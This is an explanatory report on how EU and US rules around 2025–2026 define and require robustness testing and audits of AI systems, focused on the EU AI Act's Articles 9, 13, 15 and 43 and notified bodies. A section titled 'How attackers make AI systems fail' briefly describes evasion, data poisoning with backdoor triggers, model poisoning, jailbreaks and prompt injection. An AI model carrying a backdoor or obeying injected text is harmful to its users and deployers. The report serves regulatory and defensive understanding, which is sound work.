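# Regulatory requirements for auditing AI robustness in the United States and European Union around 2025

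## What do "robustness" and "audit" mean in these rules?

A robustness audit is a structured check of whether an AI system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or components differ from what its makers expected. A hospital might audit software that reads X-rays because the hospital will one day buy a new X-ray machine. A bank might audit its fraud detector because fraudsters will look for gaps in it. Around 2025, the European Union and the United States were both writing rules that require, reward or recommend such audits. The EU put most of its rules into a single law, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024. The American rules come from federal agencies, state legislatures and voluntary guidance.

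The people who write these rules disagree on what "robustness" and "audit" mean, and the differences affect what a company has to do.

### Robustness of what, and to what

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that robustness is a new term in EU legislation and that the AI Act does not define it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrows its definition from an international standard, which describes a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The European standards bodies have adopted a technical report on neural networks that instead uses the phrase "any circumstances", which no real system could satisfy if taken literally.

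*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that definitions this general cannot guide a test. If robustness means that small changes in input cause only small changes in output, an engineer still needs to know how small the changes must be and which output to measure. The paper therefore splits the concept into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what?

A robust system keeps some measure of performance stable, and the measure that matters depends on how the system is used. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, it is precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, because showing a bad video does more damage than losing some good ones. A shop that uses cameras to spot thieves may care more about recall, the share of thieves the system catches, and accept false alarms. A dirty lens could sharply lower one of these figures and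 barely change the other. So calling a system robust is vague unless the speaker names the measure, and whoever chooses the measure has some room to cheat. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another, and they list "robustness hacking" as a subject for future research.

A definition of robustness specifies the disturbances a system should withstand. For example, a new X-ray machine can change the format or look of the images, and an unchanged model that learned from the old machine's images may then make more mistakes. The definition also specifies how far performance may fall below its undisturbed level before the system counts as having failed. Tamponi and colleagues set this tolerance according to the setting, allowing less error where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

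Researchers distinguish natural from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that nobody intended to cause harm, such as noise, faults, a new scanner or a new population of users. It includes robustness to changes the system itself causes, as when a film recommender shifts its viewers' tastes and those tastes become its later input. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs or data that someone manipulated to cause failure, often too subtly for a person looking at the input to notice.

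The two kinds call for different tests even when the systems look alike. Tamponi and colleagues compare two earlier studies of medical image classifiers, both built on the same type of neural network. In one, researchers ran six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, against a model that looked for kidney cancer in tissue images. In the other, they trained a model to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tried it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams used the same performance measure to compare results before and after the attack or the change of X-rays. But a model's success on X-rays from another country would be no evidence that it could withstand an attack, or vice versa.

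In the EU's AI Act, "robustness" covers problems with unintended causes, while resistance to attack falls under "cybersecurity". Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the European Commission's first draft of the Act. Earlier EU documents, including the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds, had counted resistance to attack as part of robustness, and one passage in the Act's preamble still does.

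American usage does not separate robustness from cybersecurity as the EU does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report on attacks against AI, use "robustness" for the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks. An American "robustness" report may therefore help a company meet the EU's cybersecurity requirement without showing that it meets the EU's robustness requirement.

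### How attackers make AI systems fail

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the whole product around it, including the user interface, sensors and databases. Attackers can go after either, during training or afterwards. Six kinds of attack matter for the rules, and the descriptions here follow the NIST report:

- An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. In one well-known case, altered images led a model to take stop signs for speed limit signs. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.
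- Data poisoning takes place during training. The attacker inserts or changes part of the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor: the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small square of white pixels.
- Model poisoning changes the model directly, through its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The danger arises when a company builds on a model from an outside supplier, or when many parties train one model together.
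- A confidentiality attack extracts information. The attacker may want to learn whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, or how the model works inside. Vassilev and colleagues file these attacks under "privacy".
- A jailbreak is a request that a user words so as to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for example to obtain instructions that the model would normally refuse to give.
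- Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its developer's instructions and untrusted text joined together. In the direct form the user types the hostile text. In the indirect form the attacker plants it in a web page or document that the system later reads, and the user may know nothing about it.

The AI Act's cybersecurity provision for high-risk systems lists evasion, data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. It does not mention jailbreaks, though Nolte and colleagues think these also belong under cybersecurity. Jailbreaks and prompt injection affect generative AI, which produces text or images, and they become more serious when a developer lets a language model browse the web or run commands on a computer.

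### Tests, audits and the people who carry them out

"Audit" has at least as many meanings as "robustness". The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted two or three definitions in use at a single event, including checks on computer chips and reviews of company practice.

Product safety has older and more clearly defined terms. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that "specified requirements are fulfilled". The term covers testing, auditing and certification. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. An auditor gathers information about the object and judges objectively how far it meets requirements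 set beforehand. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the object meets the requirements.

"Evaluation" is a looser term, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. The paper keeps "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

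An engineer who runs the X-ray software on a thousand images from the new machine and counts the errors has tested it, and a research group that describes the pattern of errors has evaluated it. An auditor starts from a criterion, such as that the software may miss at most two more cases per hundred on the new machine than on the old one. The auditor then examines the test results, who chose the images, and whether anyone left out the bad runs. Certification happens when an independent body accepts the outcome and issues a certificate. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, is a form of testing. Its findings can be used in an audit, but they are not an audit without a criterion to compare them with.

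Then there is the matter of who does the checking. ISO/IEC distinguish three positions:

- A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the product.
- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser.
- A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

Under the standard, a check is still first-party if the company hires a consultant to do it on the company's behalf and under its control.

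US government usage differs on this point. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists a "contracted second party" as one possible auditor, so a firm that counts as first-party under the international standard might count as second-party under NTIA's usage. NTIA also acknowledges that companies can audit their own systems, but it uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations. The ISO/IEC definition has no such condition. The first thing to check when a rule requires an "audit" is therefore who may perform it.

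Brundage and colleagues argue that a company knows its own system best but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. They propose four assurance levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The best current practice in AI reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from demand for audits. Their point about access still holds, because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show cannot rule out that it hid something.

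### Two styles of law

The EU regulates AI much as it regulates machinery and toys, as a product that must be safe before it goes on the market. This approach is called the New Legislative Framework: the statute sets broad requirements, and technical standards supply the detail. The AI Act places most of its demands on high-risk systems, whose use could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, as in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The provider, meaning whoever develops such a system and markets it under their own name, must show that it meets the requirements before it goes on the market. Robustness is one of these requirements, but the Act doesn't set a metric, a list of disturbances or a pass mark for it.

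The answers to both of Tamponi's questions therefore have to come from outside the statute, and standards bodies write most of them. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard as "harmonised", a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission also writes guidelines. On 19 May 2026 it published a draft on which systems count as high-risk, with guidelines on compliance to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Within the Act, the articles contain the binding obligations and the annexes add detail to them. The recitals, which are the numbered paragraphs at the front, give reasons and are not strictly binding.

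The United States has no general AI statute. The medical device regulator oversees makers of AI-based devices, banking supervisors oversee banks, and a chatbot developer's strictest rules may come from a state. Companies can also follow voluntary frameworks, such as NIST's for managing AI risk, and can be sued under ordinary liability law if their products injure someone.

The NTIA calls audits and similar checks "accountability inputs", meaning information that feeds into regulation, litigation and buyers' choices. The term suits a system in which a test report may matter most after something goes wrong, when a court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit lets a business that adopts AI document such care in advance, while the standard for reasonable care is still unsettled, but this is a prediction about how courts will reason.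 The contrast with Europe is also one of degree, since American regulators check some products, such as medical devices, before sale, and companies in the EU can also be sued.

### Duty, defence or promise

The legal consequences of skipping a robustness test depend on the legal force of the rule behind it. Some rules make the test, or the result it is meant to show, a binding duty, and a company that ignores the duty breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are binding in this way, but they do not apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those that belong to regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, following a harmonised standard will be optional, but a provider that does not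 follow one must prove in some other way that its system meets the requirement.

A test can also be a condition for a legal defence. In this case, the law does not require a company to test, but a company that has done so can use the testing to avoid liability in a lawsuit or an investigation. Lawyers call this a safe harbour or an affirmative defence, depending on how the statute works. Some US state laws contain such provisions.

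A voluntary commitment has the least force. A company promises to test, or adopts guidance that recommends testing, and no statute penalises it for declining. Leading AI companies made such commitments on safety, security and trust to the White House in 2023. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state in their report that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence.

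That status can change without any change to the guidance itself. A state legislature can make following a named NIST framework a condition for a legal defence, and a government agency can bind a supplier to the framework by writing it into a purchase contract. Even without such a statute or contract, a company that advertises testing it never did may face legal action for deceiving its customers.

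## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Under the AI Act's robustness requirement, providers of high-risk systems must build the system to satisfy Article 15, test it as Article 9 requires, and give users the information Article 13 requires about its tested performance. None of these articles sets a numerical limit on errors or on how much performance may drop under noise, faults or attack.

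According to Nolte and colleagues, the European Commission conceded in its impact assessment that companies already have to sell products that work if they want customers, but argued that the requirements would force substandard companies to improve.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, X-ray software is high-risk when medical device law requires an outside assessment of it.

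A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces
- critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, such as credit and welfare
- law enforcement
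- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas escapes the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product group in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Article 15 also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission may exempt the remaining products from parts of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law already gives equal protection. A maker of medical devices therefore cannot yet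 be sure which of the duties below will apply to it under the AI Act and which under medical device law.

General-purpose systems, such as chatbots that can both write poems and sort job applications, are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat them. Such a system is high-risk under the draft unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, from the instructions to the contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

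### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The robustness requirement has five paragraphs, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 15*, an entry in its online edition of the Act.

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

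**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies that specialise in them, but does not require it to set a pass mark.

**Paragraph 3** requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define accuracy and leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Nolte and colleagues infer from Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, that a provider needs at least one accuracy figure for the intended purpose overall and one for each specific group of people on whom the system will be used.

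This choice carries over to robustness, because researchers usually measure robustness as a difference in accuracy. They run the model on ordinary test data, run it again on noisy, shifted or attacked data, and subtract:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{disturbed}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 91% has a gap of four percentage points. The gap means little without the accuracy figures, since a model that is right 60% of the time on both sets has no gap. A provider also cannot always improve both figures together. Some researchers have found that training a model to be more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, while others think the two goals are compatible.

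**Paragraph 4** sets out the robustness requirement itself. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures. For X-ray software, a technical measure might be a filter that rejects images in an unfamiliar format, and an organisational one might be a routine for reviewing error reports from hospitals. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, but the paragraph does not require it.

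A separate rule in paragraph 4 covers systems that keep learning after sale. The provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. For example, a lender whose system learns from repayments gets data only on people who received a loan, so if the system wrongly turns down one group, it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Feedback can also affect a system that has stopped learning, such as a film recommender that shifts its viewers' tastes until its training data are out of date. The rule does not mention such systems, but Nolte and colleagues argue that the general accuracy duty in paragraph 1 may still require providers to address the problem.

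**Paragraph 5** requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Hardening a model before sale without monitoring it afterwards covers only prevention, the first of these five tasks.

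A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as proof of compliance with paragraph 5 to the extent that it covers the same requirements. Since the July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, a system also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements. Neither route covers robustness under paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues observe that this boundary is awkward because the Cybersecurity Act treats accidents as cyberthreats, whereas the AI Act treats them as a robustness issue. A company may therefore hold a security certificate that rests partly on tests for accidental failure and still have to prove its system's robustness separately.

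### Tests before the system goes on the market

Article 15 describes the result a provider must achieve, and Article 9 requires the provider to test for it. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the same online edition, requires a risk management system, a documented process that runs throughout the AI system's lifecycle. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, update the estimates with data gathered after sale, and address the risks. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

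Testing helps the provider choose these measures. Testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. These include the robustness requirement in Article 15, so robustness testing is compulsory even though the word "robustness" does not appear in Article 9.

The provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. The provider may test at any stage of development, and may include trials in real-world conditions. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

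The Act does not explain what a probabilistic threshold is. The term most naturally means a limit on how often the system may fail, with an allowance for chance in the test. Suppose the maker of the X-ray software decides that it may miss at most 5% of tuberculosis cases on images from a new machine, and wants 95% confidence in the result. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ cases would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. The maker would need to test 59 images of diseased lungs without a miss. It would need 93 images if it allowed one miss, or 299 if it lowered the limit to 1% and allowed none. The calculation works only if the images are a random sample of those the hospital will produce, which is rarely true of test sets that are easy to collect.

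Fixing a threshold in advance prevents a provider from looking at its results and then picking the metric that makes them look best. The protection is incomplete because the provider sets the threshold itself and can run informal trials first. An auditor would want to know when the provider fixed the threshold and what tests it had already run. A threshold that is too lax for the system's intended purpose breaks the rule even if the system passes, but the Act gives no figure for what counts as too lax.

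### What the provider must tell users

The provider must then give the results to the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer that uses the system. Article 15 requires the provider to declare only accuracy, but the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the system has been tested and validated and which the deployer can expect. The instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

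For the X-ray software, the instructions might give the miss rate on each type of machine in the test, the drop on blurred images, and a warning that the provider never tried the software on children's X-rays. Other items on the list matter for robustness as well:

- when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people, and specifications for the input data
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment
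- the expected lifetime of the system, and the maintenance and software updates it needs

The instructions must state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity". Because "metrics" is attached only to accuracy, a provider could argue that a verbal description of robustness is enough. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the instructions be complete and clear, or with the duty to test against metrics fixed in advance, since the provider should already have the numbers.

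Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. A hospital that connects the software to a scanner outside the stated specifications takes on a risk that the provider has told it about.

### Where the text is unclear

The duties apply to the whole system, while most robustness research tests a model on its own. A model may handle noisy images well inside a product that fails because the database returns the wrong patient's file. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. They rely on paragraph 5, which lists the training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as targets of attack. That list seems to be weak support for their conclusion because it applies only "where appropriate", and separate tests can miss failures that arise between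 components. Article 9 refers to testing high-risk AI systems, so a provider that tests each part but not the assembled product has probably not done enough.

The Act does not define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring consistency by the variance of a metric over time, that is, the average squared distance from its mean. Two systems could each find 94.5% of cases on average over four months, one scoring 94, 95, 94 and 95 and the other 99, 90, 99 and 90. Their variances would be 0.25 and 20.25. The second system is less consistent, but the Act does not specify how much variance is too much, and some is unavoidable because the inputs differ from month to month. It is also unclear how long a system must perform consistently, because "lifecycle" could mean the years in which people use the system or everything from first design to retirement. Article 2 exempts systems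 from the requirements during development unless the provider tests them in real-world conditions, which supports the shorter period. However, a provider who considers robustness only at the end of development will find it expensive to add.

The phrase "model flaws" in paragraph 5 is odd because programmers use "flaw" for a coding error, while the other items on the list are attacks that work even on a model with no coding errors. Nolte and colleagues would read it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. To identify such vulnerabilities, they propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with fixed rules written by a person, and checking whether the weakness disappears. An altered image that fools a classifier would fail against a system without a classifier, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator's password would still work, so that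 weakness is not.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 4 requires organisational measures against accidents, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions against attacks. Other EU cybersecurity laws require both technical and organisational measures. A provider would be unwise to rely on the omission, since detecting and responding to an attack takes people as well as software.

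These terms are hardest to apply to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance by weighing efficiency, fairness and local policy. Often no single decision is correct, so there is no right answer to measure accuracy against. Consistency has the same problem if it is measured as variation in accuracy. They think robustness suits agents best, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions, but they object that the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults. As a counterexample, they cite a study of German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense without any component breaking down.

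The complaint is partly fair, since backups and fail-safe plans would not have prevented those prices. But paragraph 4 expressly covers errors caused by interaction with other systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that one could read it to cover failures among several agents. Article 9 might cover failures that Article 15 does not, because it starts from risks rather than metrics. However, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, and many of an agent's failures depend on the tools and permissions that the deployer gives it.

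### How resilient is "as resilient as possible"?

A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues therefore read the first duty, robustness, as the stricter one. They explain that a provider has more control over faults in its own product than over an attacker who adapts to every defence. This explanation fits software bugs better than changes in the system's surroundings, since the maker of X-ray software has no more control over which scanner a hospital buys next than over who attacks the software.

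Articles 8 and 9 limit the duty to make a system "as resilient as possible", which, taken literally, would oblige a provider to keep adding safeguards as long as any remained. Article 8 ties the requirements to the intended purpose and the state of the art, so a provider does not have to invent new defences. Article 9 calls for "an appropriate balance" in fulfilling the requirements, which matters if more robustness reduces accuracy. It also allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Nolte and colleagues use these provisions too, and their stricter standard ultimately means the best robustness that the state of the art permits once the provider has weighed it against the other requirements.

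In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann equates acceptable risk with "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from safety regulation. On this view, a provider must keep reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The cost limit is Teichmann's addition, since Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible" and does not mention expense. A company that left out a workable safeguard to save money would therefore have a weak defence if it relied on this reading alone.

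Article 9 can also be read as requiring the provider to meet every other requirement in full first, and then deal with whatever risk remains. On that reading, an acceptable level of remaining risk would not excuse a system that is less robust than Article 15 requires. The balance rule is harder to reconcile with this reading, because it refers directly to the measures that fulfil the requirements, including Article 15. The text therefore better supports the softer reading of Article 15, but that support comes more from the balance rule and Article 8 than from the idea of acceptable risk.

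The two standards are closer than their wording suggests, because the state of the art limits both. They still differ in what a provider would have to justify. Paragraph 5 requires defences that match the circumstances and the risks, while paragraph 4 has no such qualification. A provider that leaves out a known, workable safeguard against noisy images needs a reason, such as a loss of accuracy for some patients, and should record it when making the choice. Nolte and colleagues want the Commission's upcoming guidelines on compliance to define the required level of robustness.

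## Who checks a high-risk system in the EU?

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider usually carries out the conformity assessment required before sale. Only biometric systems and AI in regulated products may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do these assessments. A company can therefore sell hiring software in the EU without any outsider having looked at its robustness tests.

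### The routes through Article 43

The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns a procedure to each group of systems:

| High-risk system | Who checks before sale | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider | Internal control (Annex VI) |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or Annex VII |
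| Other biometrics | A notified body | Annex VII |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | The product's procedure, plus parts of Annex VII |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing.

Internal control, set out in *Annex VI*, consists of three checks by the provider. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including robustness. It also verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking.

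According to Recital 125, the Act relies on providers because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but these systems pose different risks. The recital presents the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

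Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that internal control examines the quality management system only once. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets certifiers, so they are not neutral about the value of outside checks. But their objection is sound for robustness. A system can pass at launch and get worse as its surroundings change, and internal control does not require any outsider to check it later.

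If no harmonised standard or common specification exists, a maker of face recognition software must go to a notified body, while a maker of hiring software still assesses its own product, even though it has no standard to follow. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on the market, takes the notified body's place.

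### What a notified body may demand

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. Its powers over the evidence increase in steps:

1. Where relevant to its task, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
2. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run further tests.
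3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it may obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. It must give reasons for the request, and the laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

For example, a body that receives error rates for well-lit photographs of faces could ask for the rates for photographs taken in dim light, and measure them itself if the answer was unsatisfactory.

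The last step matters most for adversarial robustness. Some of the strongest evasion attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which small change to an image will most disrupt the model's output. A tester who can only submit images and see the outputs may miss weaknesses that such an attack would find. However, the body can order the provider to run the attack and then inspect the logs itself, without waiting for access to the parameters.

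If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. Under Article 44, certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

After certification, the notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality management system. It may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and it may retest a certified system. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits.

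### The evidence in the file

Every provider of a high-risk system has to prepare technical documentation, even if no notified body will read it before sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents. For robustness, the main items are:

- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system
- the testing and validation procedures, and the main characteristics of the data
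- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the cybersecurity measures
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions, such as accuracy given up for robustness
- any changes planned in advance, with the tests that cover them
- the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, a detailed description of what it did instead
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

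Annex IV requires the documentation to include all test reports, so a provider that files only its best run breaks the rule. The logs should help an auditor notice a missing report. Annex IV does not expressly require a date for the pass threshold. Article 9 requires the provider to set that threshold before testing, and a provider that wants to prove it did so should sign and date the decision separately.

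Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may give this information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies must accept.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, as ADVISORI's *Precise technical documentation for EU AI Act compliance* notes. Under Article 18, the period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, so a provider that launches X-ray software in September 2028 must keep its file until September 2038. Article 18 covers documents such as the technical file, the quality management records and the notified body's decisions. It does not list old versions of the model or the test images, which anyone repeating a disputed test would need. A careful provider will keep those too, as far as privacy law allows.

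### Medical devices and other products

EU device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs a diagnosis, and that requirement also makes such software high-risk under the AI Act. The maker of the X-ray software goes through a single assessment under the device procedure, in which the notified body also checks whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements.

In June 2025, national device authorities and the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, issued joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the two laws combine. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, points to Question 27 of that guidance for the integrated procedure.

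The 2026 amendment left this arrangement in place. The Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, though no longer to machinery. Team-NB saw little difference for developers, who would otherwise have had to meet the same requirements under device law.

The amendment changed what the assessment of a product must include. Under some product-law procedures, a notified body examines a product's design but never audits the company. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the original Article 43 for accepting this, because a single inspection cannot show how a company will deal with a system whose behaviour changes. They also criticised the Commission's proposed remedy, which added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the Annex VII provisions on data access and testing. Some systems could then have passed based only on the company's procedures.

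The European Parliament and Council adopted a version that addresses both complaints. The assessment must now cover the quality management system, with the periodic audits described above, and the notified body keeps its powers over data, tests and the trained model.

Jacobs and colleagues found another gap, which remains open. Device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even when a failure could kill the patient. AI in these devices may therefore not count as high-risk, in which case the robustness requirement would not apply. Jacobs and colleagues think this gap could include custom-made software that guides treatment, where AI is attractive because it can tailor treatment to one person.

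Some product laws, including those on toys and certain boats, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Including high-risk AI therefore does not by itself require a notified body, but the manufacturer must use one if no such standards or specifications exist.

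### How many notified bodies are there?

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from the German regulator, explains that an organisation can become a notified body only after a member state verifies and designates it. The state must then inform the Commission and the other member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission gives each body a number and publishes a list of them, which a provider should consult before planning an assessment.

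The public record is clearer about the authorities that designate these bodies than about the bodies themselves. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority, which designates the bodies, and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. The number of fully designated bodies was therefore probably small then.

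Each body is designated only for certain types of system, so the total number of bodies would tell a provider little. The 2026 amendment introduced codes for these types, with separate codes for emotion recognition, image and video processing, and generative AI. A designation for toys does not allow a body to certify X-ray software.

Device makers have long worried about a shortage of organisations to review AI devices. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that such a shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation. An interviewee in Medical Device Network blamed the designation procedure more than any lack of bodies that were ready. Team-NB similarly complained that lawmakers had added one year to the transition in the 2026 agreement after leaving almost two years "largely unused".

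As a stopgap, the amendment lets bodies already designated under a product law assess AI in those products if the authorities have checked certain points, including the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in medical devices start. But the article itself sets only a deadline for the application, not an end date for the power, so a body with a pending application could argue that it may continue. Device makers may want to ask their notified body about this well before 2028.

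Biometric providers have no equivalent stopgap. If harmonised standards and common specifications are still missing when their duties start on 2 December 2027, these providers will need a body designated under the AI Act to assess their systems. Without one, they could not lawfully launch a new system unless an authority grants an exemption for exceptional reasons such as public security.

### When a cybersecurity assessment counts

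The Cybersecurity Act, one of the two laws that can help a provider meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, sets up voluntary certification schemes. Under Article 42, a certificate counts only if the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. A "statement of conformity" also counts. Manufacturers issue these statements themselves under schemes that allow it for lower-risk products, so the evidence may again come from a company's check of its own product.

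A certification scheme might examine encryption, passwords and updates without testing whether attackers can poison the training data or fool the model with altered images. The provider would then still have to show that its defences against those attacks are adequate.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this rule applies only if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet that law's requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A declaration that does not cover AI-specific attacks is a weak basis for relying on the rule.

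The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so the maker of the X-ray software cannot use this route. It may suit a provider of hiring software.

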